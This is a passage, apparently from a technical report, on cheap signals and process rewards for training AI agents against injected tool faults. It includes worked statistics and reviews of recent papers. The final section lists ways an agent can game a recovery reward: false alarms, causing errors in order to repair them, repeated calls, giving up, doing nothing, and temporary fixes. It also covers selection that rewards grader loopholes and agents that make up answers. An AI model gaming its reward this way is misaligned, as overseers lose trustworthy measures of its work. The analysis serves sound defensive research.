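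Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a pass-or-fail judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, its verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. This means ρ² is at most one half. In their experiments, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. The limit may not apply to a PRM that receives the private record of the fault, since its task is easier than the agent's.

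The trainer should calculate learnability from the corrected pass rate p as p(1−p) plus the variance of the estimate. This replaces the n/(n−1) adjustment, which is right only for a plain pass rate.

### When the signal costs more than it saves

Let a full rollout cost 1 and let r be the cost of reading the signal, including both the steps up to that point and the scoring. Finishing the rollout then costs 1 − r, and the total is rN + (1−r)n. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the trainer finishes this share of the rollouts:

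n/N = √[r(1−ρ²) / ((1−r)ρ²)]

If the formula gives 1 or more, the trainer should finish every rollout, and the signal saves nothing. It gives less than 1 only when r(1−ρ²) is smaller than (1−r)ρ², which simplifies to:

ρ² > r

The share of the outcome's variance that the signal predicts therefore has to exceed the share of the rollout's cost needed to read it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule for combining cheap and expensive ratings. That rule reduces to this condition when V is accurate.

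Putting the best share back into the variance formula gives the cost relative to full rollouts of the same precision:

relative cost = (√[(1−ρ²)(1−r)] + √[ρ²r])²

For the refund agent with ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the trainer should finish 37.5% of the rollouts. Running 160 short rollouts and finishing 60 of them is as precise as running 100 full rollouts but uses only as much compute as 80, a saving of 20%. With ρ = 0.5, the saving is less than half a percent.

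| Correlation ρ | Saving at r = 0.05 | Saving at r = 0.2 | Saving at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.4% | None |
| 0.6 | 16% | 3% | None |
| 0.8 | 42% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 37% | 11% |

A correlation of 0.8 is a high standard. If half of the rollouts pass and the signal is a yes-or-no prediction that is equally accurate for passes and failures, ρ = 2 × accuracy − 1. Reaching 0.8 then requires 90% accuracy, and breaking even at r = 0.2 requires 72%. Accuracy on completed rollouts doesn't count, because r is then 1 and the signal can't save anything.

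Lowering r is often easier than raising ρ. Suppose the fault fires at step 10 of 40 and the agent's response is clear by step 12. If rollouts start from the beginning, r is 0.3, and a signal with ρ = 0.8 saves 12%. If the trainer can save the environment just before the fault and start every rollout there, a short rollout takes 2 steps and a full one takes 30. This lowers r to about 0.07, and the signal saves 38%. But the result applies only to that starting point, so the trainer should use several such points.

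The trainer can save more compute by choosing which rollouts to finish. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a rollout's chance of being finished should rise with the signal's expected error, and that each finished rollout should be weighted by the inverse of that chance. Suppose half of the agents check the account and always pass, while the other half pay again and pass half the time. Stopping the first group early and finishing the second cuts compute by 40% at r = 0.2 with no loss of precision. Finishing rollouts at random would save only 2%. The trainer still has to finish an occasional rollout from the first group to confirm that those agents always pass.

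### Why noticing saves almost nothing

Across Kraishan's four faults, agents noticed about 82% of the faults and recovered in about 56% of trials. These figures and the odds ratio of 1.51 for noticing imply recovery rates of roughly 57% when the agent noticed the fault and 47% when it did not. The correlation (ρ) between noticing and recovery is then only about 0.08, so ρ² is about 0.006. Labels for noticing would therefore save less than 1% of the full rollouts, even if they took no effort to produce.

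This correlation is weak partly because the measure of recovery is noisy. If agents that have truly recovered match the reference state 63.3% of the time, as often as two clean runs matched each other, and agents that have not recovered never match it, the correlation between noticing and true recovery would be about 0.19, more than twice the measured value. Even then, the signal would be worth using only if reading it took less than 4% of a rollout. In Kraishan's trials, the median fault fired at step 3, and the reference solutions took a median of only 7 calls.

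A trainer should therefore compare signals against a verdict that is the same whenever the agent has done the same job, because an inconsistent verdict can make a useful signal look worthless.

### Stopping when the outcome looks certain

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how early an agent's final result becomes predictable in *EarlyEval*. They collected more than 21,000 finished rollouts from three benchmarks and trained two small classifiers on partial versions of them, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use features such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent steps. As soon as either classifier is confident enough, the system stops the rollout and records the predicted result.

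To test this on unfamiliar agents, they held out one agent at a time and trained on the others. On TerminalBench, they also ran two separate tests, one without any training rollouts that used the held-out agent's model and one without any that used its scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools).

| Benchmark | Agents | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
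| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 16 | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench (command line), unfamiliar model | 37 | 25.4% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 37 | 17.7% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 22 | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped 35% of the rollouts and predicted 95% of those correctly. Less cautious stopping saved 63% of the steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points. Shi and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds in the table after seeing how much error each produced, so the error on a new benchmark could be larger.

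On Toolathlon, early stopping removed 23% of the steps but 44% of the input tokens, because an agent's conversation grows with every step and the model reprocesses it each time. A short rollout may therefore take less compute than its share of the steps suggests, which makes correction more worthwhile.

Much of the predictive information came from the behavioural features. Removing them cut the saving on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 16.4%, whereas removing all information about the reference solution cut it only to 24.7%. Outside SWE-bench Verified, failure was much easier to predict than success. With an unfamiliar scaffold on TerminalBench, the success classifier was right about at most 77% of the rollouts it stopped, and on Toolathlon its confidence was almost never high enough to stop a rollout.

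This creates a bias, because a system that mostly predicts failure will mostly err by recording passes as failures. On TerminalBench with unfamiliar models, the failure classifier alone lowered agents' success rates by 2.0 points on average, and by 4.6 points for one of the strongest agents.

A small bias may be worth accepting to save steps. If p is near 0.5, a signal that saves 26% of the steps but adds a 1.1-point bias improves the estimate for budgets up to about 540 full rollouts per fault. With a bias of 4.6 points and the 17% saving recorded for that agent, the limit is only about 20 rollouts.

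The trainer could remove the bias by finishing a random share of the stopped rollouts and correcting for the errors they reveal, but this would lose most of the saving. By a rough calculation from the SWE-bench figures, with p near 0.5, the best share to finish is just under half, and the saving falls from 26% to about 7%. The correction adds a lot of noise because each wrong prediction found in the sample also has to represent others in the rollouts that were not finished.

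None of the three benchmarks had injected faults, and the classifiers could easily misjudge rollouts that do. Shi and colleagues describe repeating the same edit while the error message stays the same as a typical sign of failure, but repeating a call is the right response to a temporary timeout. A classifier trained only on ordinary rollouts might therefore stop agents just as they start to recover, so its training data needs to include finished rollouts with faults.

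### Stopping when the rollouts look alike

A trainer can predict whether a group will have zero variance without predicting each result. Zhai and Wang compare the actions of the eight rollouts in a group after step 10 of 30. For each pair, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one action sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, they stop the group and leave it out of training.

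This rule stopped 21 of their 100 groups, and 17 of those 21 had zero variance. It stopped half of the groups that always succeeded and 10 of the 25 that always failed. The other 15 failing groups got stuck in different ways, so their actions did not look alike. In a second run, 19 of the 20 groups it stopped had zero variance.

They then trained a model four times with the rule and four times without it. Training was 10.7% faster with the rule. The success rate on unseen tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

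The method needs no PRM and directly targets what a fault score should measure, but similar actions don't always lead to similar results. The four wrongly stopped groups all searched drawers in the same order at first but later had different outcomes. Faults can make this worse. Suppose a payment request times out in every run, but the payment went through before the timeout in only half of them. Eight agents that all pay again will then take identical actions but get different results. The comparison's ability to separate useful groups from useless ones also ranged from no better than chance to perfect across the six task types.

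### Scores that only rank rollouts within a group

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, end a programming agent's rollouts after a fixed number of steps and train the agent on a judge's scores for the unfinished work. The judge grades all the rollouts in a group against the same task-specific criteria.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained on rollouts of at most 40 steps solved 51.6% of unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 49.7% when trained on full rollouts and final results. Its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The token figure doesn't include writing the criteria, for which a stronger model compared earlier finished rollouts of the same tasks. The 1.9-point advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

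Such scores can't replace pass rates. The method only requires the judge to rank rollouts of the same task at the same cutoff, so all the scores in a group can be too high or too low, by an amount that differs between groups. An average score of 0.6 for one fault and 0.4 for another doesn't show which has the higher pass rate. The trainer also can't measure a fault's damage by subtracting the score after it from the score before it.

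Correction is possible in principle, because a constant error within a group cancels out. But in pairs where one rollout passed and the other failed, the judge ranked the passing one higher only 60.9% of the time, counting ties as wrong. If we treat that as the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction, the correlation is about 0.2 and ρ² is about 0.05. The short rollouts averaged 37 steps and the full ones 60, so r is about 0.6. By the cost rule, the trainer would do better to finish every rollout.

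The good training result does not contradict this. Training can benefit from rewarding sensible early work even when it doesn't decide the final result, and the judge found differences between rollouts in many groups where every rollout had the same final result. A fault score based on p, however, needs a signal that predicts the result.

### Lower variance from a different target

Some methods promise less noise from step-level rewards without making the same quantity easier to estimate. Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, train agents on tasks made up of several turns. Each turn earns 1 if the agent makes all the tool calls in a reference solution and 0 otherwise. If F is the discounted sum of later rewards, their theorem compares two ways of valuing a turn:

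standard value = reward now + F

ToolVerse value = reward now + λ × g × F

Here g is 1 if the current turn is correct and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight below 1. The theorem assumes that the current reward is fixed once the agent has acted, so only F is random. For a correct turn, the variance is therefore λ² times the standard variance, or a quarter of it at the default λ = 0.5.

The algebra is right, but λ also halves the average contribution of later rewards. Halving any random number cuts its variance to a quarter without making its average easier to distinguish from zero. For a fault score, the result would be a more precise estimate of something other than p.

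The method's ablation shows that low variance isn't enough. Setting λ = 0 counts only the current turn and makes the theorem's variance zero, but this version scored 33.75% on the Berkeley benchmark and 27.33% on τ²-bench, below both the full method (37.50% and 32.37%) and ordinary GRPO (35.25% and 30.10%). Down-weighting later rewards may well be a good compromise for training, but these results don't show that it saves rollouts when scoring a task.

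Zhou and colleagues use the factor g to stop an agent from getting credit for a wrong turn that happens to end well, but g can also deny credit for a sensible response to an injected fault. If the reference solution comes from a clean run and the fault blocks a tool it uses, an agent that switches to another tool fails to match the reference, so it gets no credit for that turn or for anything it achieves later. To avoid this, the trainer would have to write a new reference solution for each fault.

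### What makes a substitute outcome valid

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they judge a drug by a laboratory measurement instead of waiting to see which patients survive. The measurement can correlate with survival and still be a poor guide to whether the drug helps. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who didn't.

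Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid substitute. The treatment must affect both the substitute and the true outcome, the substitute must predict the true outcome, and the substitute must capture the treatment's whole effect. For fault scoring, the fault takes the place of the treatment, and the last condition becomes:

P(pass | signal, fault) = P(pass | signal)

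Among rollouts with the same signal, the pass rate must not depend on which fault the trainer injected. If V is 0.5, half of the agents should pass whether they met a timeout or a stale value. A V that is accurate for each fault meets this condition, which is another reason to include the private record of the fault in the PRM's input. Noticing probably does not meet it, since recovery rates differ between timeouts and missing tools.

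The type of fault can strongly affect how agents respond. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents honestly reported failure in 78.1% of rollouts where the system denied them permission to read a file, and in 53.4% of those that required a login. When a tool returned only part of the data, they often made up an answer. A signal such as "the agent continues without complaint" could therefore be a good sign after one type of fault and a bad sign after another.

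Later work on clinical trials, notably by Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues in 2000, separates two kinds of correlation between a substitute outcome and the true outcome. The first is across patients, where those with a better substitute outcome also have a better true outcome. The second is across treatments, where those that improve the substitute also improve the true outcome. Rollouts correspond to patients and faults to treatments. To correct a fault's pass rate, the signal must therefore correlate with passing across rollouts of that fault, while to replace pass rates, the average signal must correlate with the pass rate across faults.

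### Checking a signal before relying on it

To check a signal, the trainer needs to run a random sample of rollouts to completion. Choosing the sample before reading the signal is safest, because finishing only the most promising rollouts would make the pass rate too high. If the trainer uses the signal to decide which rollouts to finish, every rollout must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the analysis must weight the results accordingly.

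The trainer then calculates the correlation across rollouts of the same fault and averages it over the faults of each type. Pooling all the faults can badly overstate the correlation. Suppose half of the rollouts have a fault with a pass rate of 0.9, half have one with a pass rate of 0.1, and the signal only identifies the fault. The pooled correlation is 0.8, which would suggest a saving of 20% at r = 0.2, but the correlation within each fault is zero, so the signal saves nothing.

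With 60 finished rollouts, the standard error of a correlation near 0.5 is about 0.1. That is enough to tell a very good signal from a useless one, but not to tell whether a signal close to the break-even point is above or below it. In those close cases the trainer should finish the rollouts, since the signal would save very little.

For replacement, the trainer also has to measure the bias, which is the average difference between V and the final result. This usually takes fewer rollouts than measuring p directly. In the refund example, the difference has a variance of 0.09 after the agent's response, so 36 finished rollouts give a standard error of 0.05, while the pass rate needs 100 for the same standard error. The main saving comes from sharing those 36 rollouts among many faults of the same type. To check whether the faults are similar enough to share a bias estimate, the trainer can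 leave each one out in turn, estimate the bias from the others, and see whether that estimate gives the right pass rate for the one left out.

The check has to continue as the agent and the tasks change. In Yao and colleagues' training runs, the judge's agreement with final results ranged from 53.9% to 70.1% over time. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, found a similar problem with a judge that used fixed criteria to predict rewards in a simulated shop. Its average error was 0.158 on clothing tasks and about 0.225 when modified agents shopped for other goods, although nobody had tuned the judge to the clothing tasks. A low average error is also not enough because, as Teng and colleagues point out, a judge used for selection has to rank the candidates close to the cut-off correctly.

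A trainer who uses correction can do this monitoring without running extra rollouts, because every round already includes randomly chosen full rollouts. If ρ² for a fault type falls below r, the trainer can go back to finishing every rollout of that type. Replacement doesn't reveal such a drop, so a trainer who uses it has to set aside some full rollouts in every round just to check V.

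## Faults that every rollout fails or every rollout survives

A trainer who ranks faults by final success will put those that all eight rollouts fail or all eight survive at the bottom. Such ties can become more common during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of the training steps in an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems produced zero-variance groups, and that the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. On long agent tasks, most early ties are failures. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) puts an untrained open model's pass rate on such tasks at roughly one in ten or lower, and calculates that at a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight fail completely.

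When all eight rollouts fail, we learn little about why. The true pass rate could be as high as 31%, because at that rate all eight would still fail 5% of the time. The agent may be one step short of the right recovery, or nowhere near it. The fault may be impossible to recover from, or the grader may reject the correct response. The verdicts are the same in all these cases, so we can only distinguish them by examining the steps.

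### Where a difference can come from

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain when step scores help. Let O be the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), F a process score for the steps, and b its weight. If the training reward is R = O + bF, its variance within a group is:

Var(R) = Var(O) + b²Var(F) + 2b Cov(O, F)

The last term is positive if passing rollouts tend to have better process scores and negative if they tend to have worse ones, in which case the process score partly cancels the outcome. When every rollout has the same outcome, Var(O) and Cov(O, F) are zero and only b²Var(F) remains, so the group provides a training signal only if the process scores differ.

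Suppose the refund agent fails four times after the lost confirmation. The process score gives half a point for opening the account at any time after the timeout, and another half for opening it before paying again. The weight b is 0.2.

| After the timeout, the agent... | O | F | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays again and closes the case | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| pays again, opens the account and leaves both refunds in place | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
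| pays again, opens the account and reverses both refunds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| opens the account, overlooks the refund and pays again | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | +1.41 |

Var(F) is 0.125, so Var(R) is 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005. Training now favours the agent that looked before paying, although it failed too.

Hu and colleagues report a group of eight rollouts that all got zero from the final check. The task was to build a clean database from damaged sales records. Two rollouts submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of context, and one built the whole database correctly but never submitted it. The paper's progress score distinguished between these rollouts because it compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate states.

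They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without the progress score. With final results only, its average score on a set of computing and mathematics tasks stayed at its pre-training level of 0.25. With the progress score, the average rose to 0.29, and the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%. The test set is small, so the second increase probably comes from solving one extra task.

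### Where progress scores worked and where they did nothing

Li and Shi tested their account on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The process score gave credit whenever a step reduced the number of goals left to prove. In each run without this score, about 16 of 40 updates had no signal because every rollout in the group had failed. Adding the score eliminated such updates.

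The progress score also made training faster. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model took an average of 4.4 iterations to reach 90% success, compared with 7.0 when trained on outcomes alone. Each average covers five runs, except that the 7.0 leaves out one run that broke down. With a 30-billion-parameter model, three of the five outcome-only runs broke down under the same optimiser, and none of those with the progress score did. Both methods ended at 100% success in the runs that didn't break down. Repeated runs were important because an earlier single run had shown a 2.4-fold speed-up, which reversed when Li and Shi ran the same configuration again.

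Results were similar on file-handling tasks with four linked stages, which the untrained model solved about 8% of the time. The share of iterations without a signal fell from 65% to 8%. Drawing new rollouts until the outcomes differed reduced it only to 54% and required 5.6 times as many rollouts as the training used.

For software repair, the obvious progress score is the share of failing tests that the agent fixes. Li and Shi examined 48 repair tasks and found that two-thirds had only one failing test, so for those tasks the share is the same as the outcome. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model 156 times on the remaining third, and it never fixed a failing test. F was zero in every run, so adding it to the reward would have changed nothing.

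They then tried a different score on another set of repair tasks, using a smaller model that solved almost none of them. The score rewarded disciplined work, such as running tests and making checkable edits, and penalised repeating a failed command or editing without testing. Under outcome-only training, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per rollout throughout. With the new score, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of the increase is expected because the score rewarded those actions, but the penalised habits declined too. The score clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but the agent still solved no tasks, and there is no evidence that the change brought it closer to a solution.

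Another of their tests resembles a quiet fault. Before writing to a protected file, the agent must read an access file and request permission. If it skips either step, the write reports success but does nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions contained the rule. Training on outcomes and training with a progress score both failed completely. The progress scores differed in about a quarter of the iterations, but they could not reward reading the access file because no rollout did so. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out task.

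A trainer therefore has to check which steps cause the differences in F. If the refund agent never opens the account, training on differences in how politely it writes to the customer won't teach it to open the account.

### Differences that teach the wrong thing

In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a simple process score, the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that rollout. They applied it only when every rollout in a group had failed. Adding it to an existing training method raised a small model's success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 86.7% to 92.2%.

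Replacing the scores with random numbers or shuffling them between rollouts lowered success to between 74.2% and 83.6%, below the 86.7% achieved with no extra signal. Variance alone therefore doesn't help, and a PRM that scores recoveries almost at random could make training worse. With plain GRPO, using the real score in every group also lowered success, from 72.8% to 68.3%, whereas using it only in all-failed groups raised success to 74.5%.

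Even a useful process score may not measure how close a failed rollout came to success. Yang and colleagues let the agent continue 246 pairs of failed rollouts for another 25 steps each. The higher-scoring rollouts succeeded 11 times and the lower-scoring ones 8 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their score helped by encouraging exploration. A high average F may therefore not mean that a fault every rollout fails is nearly solved.

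Researchers can also give restored variance too much credit for an improvement. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a fact-checking model with a pass-or-fail reward, and it made no progress in 350 steps. A reward with several parts, most of them for the quality of the reasoning, raised the model's score from 64.9 to 69.0 on a standard accuracy measure. They attribute the initial lack of progress to vanishing variance. But they put the initial pass rate at about 0.37, and at that rate only 2.5% of groups of eight rollouts would all pass or all fail. The richer reward may have helped mainly by specifying what a good answer contains.

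In every all-failed group, the process score has its full effect however small its weight b, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks along with b. In the refund table, the advantages would be ±1.41 whether b were 0.2 or 0.02. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrates the danger with a small reward for predicting the next observation correctly. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the household agents ended up completing almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those trained without the extra reward.

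A trainer can avoid this by normalising F separately and applying the weight afterwards. With a weight of 0.2, the best of the four failed refunds then has an advantage of 0.28 instead of 1.41. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) subtracts the average score of the failed rollouts from the process score and multiplies the result by the weight, without any division. This would give the same refund an advantage of 0.10. The paper's model solved 74.9% of problems on a mathematics test, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training with twice as many rollouts per problem.

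### Partial credit under injected faults

None of these experiments injected tool failures into training, but Chen and colleagues did in Bench2Robust. Their reward has one formula for completed tasks and one for failures:

completed: reward = e × r

not completed: reward = 0.3 × (required actions carried out / all required actions) × r

The efficiency factor e starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor r is normally 1, but falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four or more times. A failed rollout earns 0.225 if it completes three of four required actions and 0.075 if it completes one. This partial credit produces differences in reward between rollouts in the 38% of training tasks that would otherwise have had none.

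Their groups complicate the comparison, however, because each normalises eight clean runs together with eight faulted ones. Suppose all the clean runs earn 1, while half of the faulted runs earn 0.225 and half earn 0.075. The higher-scoring faulted runs then have an advantage of about −0.8 and the lower-scoring ones about −1.2, so training pushes the agent away from both. If the trainer normalised the faulted runs separately, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A mixed group can also have high variance that comes entirely from the presence of the fault, not from how the agent handled it.

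Training improved recovery. On 402 unseen retail tasks with injected faults, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 20.1% to 26.4%, while the model's pass rate without faults stayed at about 64%. Giving the untrained model a written summary of which tools tend to recover, and what to do when they fail, raised the pass rate more, to 36.9%. Combining training with the summary raised it to 40.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and training alone raised its pass rate by 4.1 points.

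It is unclear how much partial credit contributed to these gains, because the trained agents also had the written summary during training and met progressively harder scenarios, and no comparison removed only the partial credit. On the full set of tasks, an ordinary GRPO run without the summary left the pass rate under faults almost unchanged, at 23.0% compared with 23.2% for the untrained model. Each trained model also comes from a single training run.

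### Valid tool calls as a tie-breaker

The reward for valid tool calls in *The Cost of Failure* is part of a method called Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping. The method normalises success and the share of valid calls separately within the group, then mixes them:

advantage = (1 − λ) × success advantage + λ × validity advantage

In an all-failed or all-passed group, the success advantage is zero and only the validity advantage remains. The researchers tested the method on mathematics with code, chart reading and household tasks, with two model sizes for each. In all six settings, it beat outcome-only training by 3.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It also beat adding the same validity score directly to the reward by 2.2 to 7.6 points. In the one setting where they varied λ, 0.5 worked best, and larger values eventually reduced accuracy. The gains were measured across all training groups, so it is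 unclear how much came from the all-failed and all-passed ones.

This score can be badly wrong for injected faults. In the refund example, every agent makes a valid call to look up the order and then a payment call that times out. An agent that then opens the account and closes the case has made two valid calls out of three, and so has an agent that pays again and closes the case. An agent that pays again, opens the account and reverses the extra refund has made four valid calls out of five, which is the highest score of the three.

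Excluding the injected timeout from the count removes the unfair penalty, but every agent then scores 1, so they tie again. Valid calls are more informative when a tool stays blocked, because an agent that keeps calling it scores lower than one that switches to an alternative.

### Faults that every rollout survives

Suppose eight refund rollouts all end with exactly one refund. Three agents checked the account, three closed the case without checking, and two issued the refund twice and then reversed the extra one. A score based only on final success would count the fault as mastered, although five of the eight agents handled it badly.

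The best remedy is usually to improve how the grader decides pass or fail. If the grader counts every refund issued, the two agents that paid twice fail, and the observed pass rate becomes 0.75. To catch the agents that never checked whether the payment went through, the trainer can add a version of the fault in which it did not. Both changes make hidden differences in behaviour affect final success, so ordinary learnability can measure them.

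A process score can help with rules that are hard to build into the verdict. Li and Shi trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every rollout. Penalising violations and rewarding compliance brought violations close to zero without reducing success. The outcome reward is still needed, because agents trained on a penalty alone learned to stop trying. The next section covers that failure.

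Rewards for efficiency can discourage agents from verifying their work. Under the Bench2Robust formula, a pass in 13 turns scores 0.98 and a pass in 15 turns scores 0.94. If half of a group spends two extra turns verifying the result, those agents get an advantage of −1 and the agents that skipped verification get +1. A trainer who wants agents to verify should exempt verification steps from the length penalty.

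The method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also needs a change when every rollout passes. It subtracts the average process score only from failed rollouts, so every passing rollout with a positive score is reinforced, including those that recovered badly. Subtracting the group's average would penalize rollouts that recovered worse than average.

### Deciding whether to keep an all-failed fault

A trainer should first confirm that a solution exists. The most direct way is to script the correct recovery, using the same broken tools and only information the agent could obtain, and check that the grader passes it. If a script is impractical, a stronger model can attempt the task. One pass shows that a solution exists, but many failures don't rule one out.

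Hu and colleagues build this guarantee into their tasks. They generate a complete, correct dataset, then damage it with reversible operations such as duplicating records or inserting stale values. The agent's files therefore always contain enough information to restore the original. With either approach, a trainer no longer needs the rule that a fault scores zero until the agent has solved it once.

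If the script fails, the fault may be impossible to recover from or the grader may be wrong. For example, the grader in Bench2Robust never counts stopping as a pass, so when a fault blocks every route, every rollout fails however well the agent behaves. The trainer should either give credit for stopping and reporting the problem or drop the fault.

The next step is to check whether the eight failed rollouts differ in process score on a step that matters, which takes little extra work because the rollouts are already available. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts all pass or all fail as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the pass rate. The same formula works for any yes-or-no step. Suppose the refund agent passes in 2% of rollouts but opens the account before paying again in 30%. In a group of eight, there is then only a 15% chance that the outcomes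 differ, but a 94% chance that some rollouts open the account first and others don't.

Li and Shi recommend measuring this spread before training. In their experiments, process scores helped a lot where the spread was high and not at all where it was near zero, although Li and Shi had only a few training results to compare. Some of the spread in a PRM's scores will be error, so the trainer should read the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts to confirm that they differ in how the agent handled the fault.

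| Does a solution exist? | Do process scores differ in a relevant step? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Drop the fault, or give credit for stopping and reporting |
| Yes | Yes | Keep it and include the process score in the training reward |
| Yes | No | Soften it or add a demonstration, then test again |
| Yes | Still no after softening | Drop it until the agent has improved |

Keeping the fault makes sense only if the training reward includes the process score. Otherwise the trainer should soften the fault until some rollouts pass.

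To make the lost confirmation easier to recover from, the trainer could change the error message to say that the payment may have gone through, or start some rollouts just after the agent has opened the account. As the pass rate rises, the trainer can gradually remove this help. If the agent never takes the crucial step even with help, a demonstration is the better choice, as in the test with the access file.

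All-failed faults that are kept also need to be ranked separately. In the refund table, the variance of the reward was 0.005, which equals the learnability of a fault with a pass rate of about 0.005. All-failed faults would almost never be selected if they were ranked on that scale. Raising b would lift them, but it would also increase the process score's influence in groups where the outcomes already differ. It is simpler to reserve a small, fixed share of training for these faults and choose among them by the spread of a process score that the trainer has checked.

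Once some rollouts pass, the trainer can move the fault back to the main list and score it by learnability. The trainer should then need the process score less. In one of Yang and colleagues' household runs, the share of comparisons that relied on it fell from 29.4% at epoch 10 to 4.7% at epoch 150.

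## How agents and fault generators can game the signal

Once a process score counts towards the training reward, an agent can learn to raise the score without getting better at handling faults. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score that works at first can stop working. Early in training, high scores usually go with good work. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards behaviour that was rare in the data used to build the scorer, and high scores for that behaviour no longer mean good work. The danger therefore depends on how strongly training optimises the score.

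### Measuring, selecting and rewarding

| Use of the signal | What adapts to raise it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how a fault affects the agent | Nothing | Tests of finished language-model agents |
| Selecting or generating faults that score highly | The set of faults | Mazes, games and robot navigation |
| Rewarding the agent | The agent's behaviour | Language models trained on proofs, search, tool use and judging |

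A signal that predicts failures fairly well can still fail as a training reward. Li and Shi had a small model judge its own rollouts on airline customer-service tasks. Its judgements were fairly good at predicting failures that broke no written rule, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for a set of checkable rules. When they used these judgements as the training reward, the agent's average task reward fell from 0.01 to zero. Training on final success raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

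Selecting faults from a fixed list also puts less optimisation pressure on a score than training a generator to maximise it. Mead and colleagues note that PVL and MaxMC had worked for choosing which random mazes to replay. The same scores did poorly when a generator learned to build mazes that maximised them.

### What selection alone can get wrong

If a trainer uses the signal only to select faults, the agent has no reason to raise it, but the selection still favours faults whose learnability is overestimated. Suppose 100 candidate faults all have a true learnability of 0.10, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The five highest estimates will average about 0.16. With 10,000 candidates, the top five will average about 0.20, so searching more candidates makes the overestimate worse.

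Scoring the selected faults again on new rollouts removes the part of the scoring error that was due to chance. It doesn't remove systematic error. A PRM that scores a certain error message wrongly will do so again, and only full rollouts will reveal the mistake.

Selection can also lead the agent to game the final verdict. Suppose the grader for one fault has a loophole, and the agent exploits it in half of its rollouts and fails the rest. The pass rate is 0.5, so the fault gets the highest learnability score and goes into the training set. Training on final success then teaches the agent to use the loophole every time. A value estimate trained on the same verdicts would select this fault too.

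### How an agent can raise its score

An agent that earns reward from a recovery signal has at least six ways to raise it without recovering better.

| Route | Symptom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting problems that are not there | Reports also rise in clean runs | Training of a judge model |
| Causing errors to repair them | More repairs than injected faults | Predicted only |
| Repeating calls | More calls, but no new information used | Training of search agents |
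| Giving up early | More hand-overs on solvable tasks | Predicted only |
| Doing nothing | Fewer errors and no successes | Training on theorem proving |
| Making a temporary fix | The state is right at the end but not after a restart | Tests of finished agents |

An agent that earns credit for noticing faults and loses nothing for false alarms has an incentive to report too many. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. They first rewarded recall, the share of human reviewers' points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. Even without a reward for noticing faults, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of Kraishan's clean runs.

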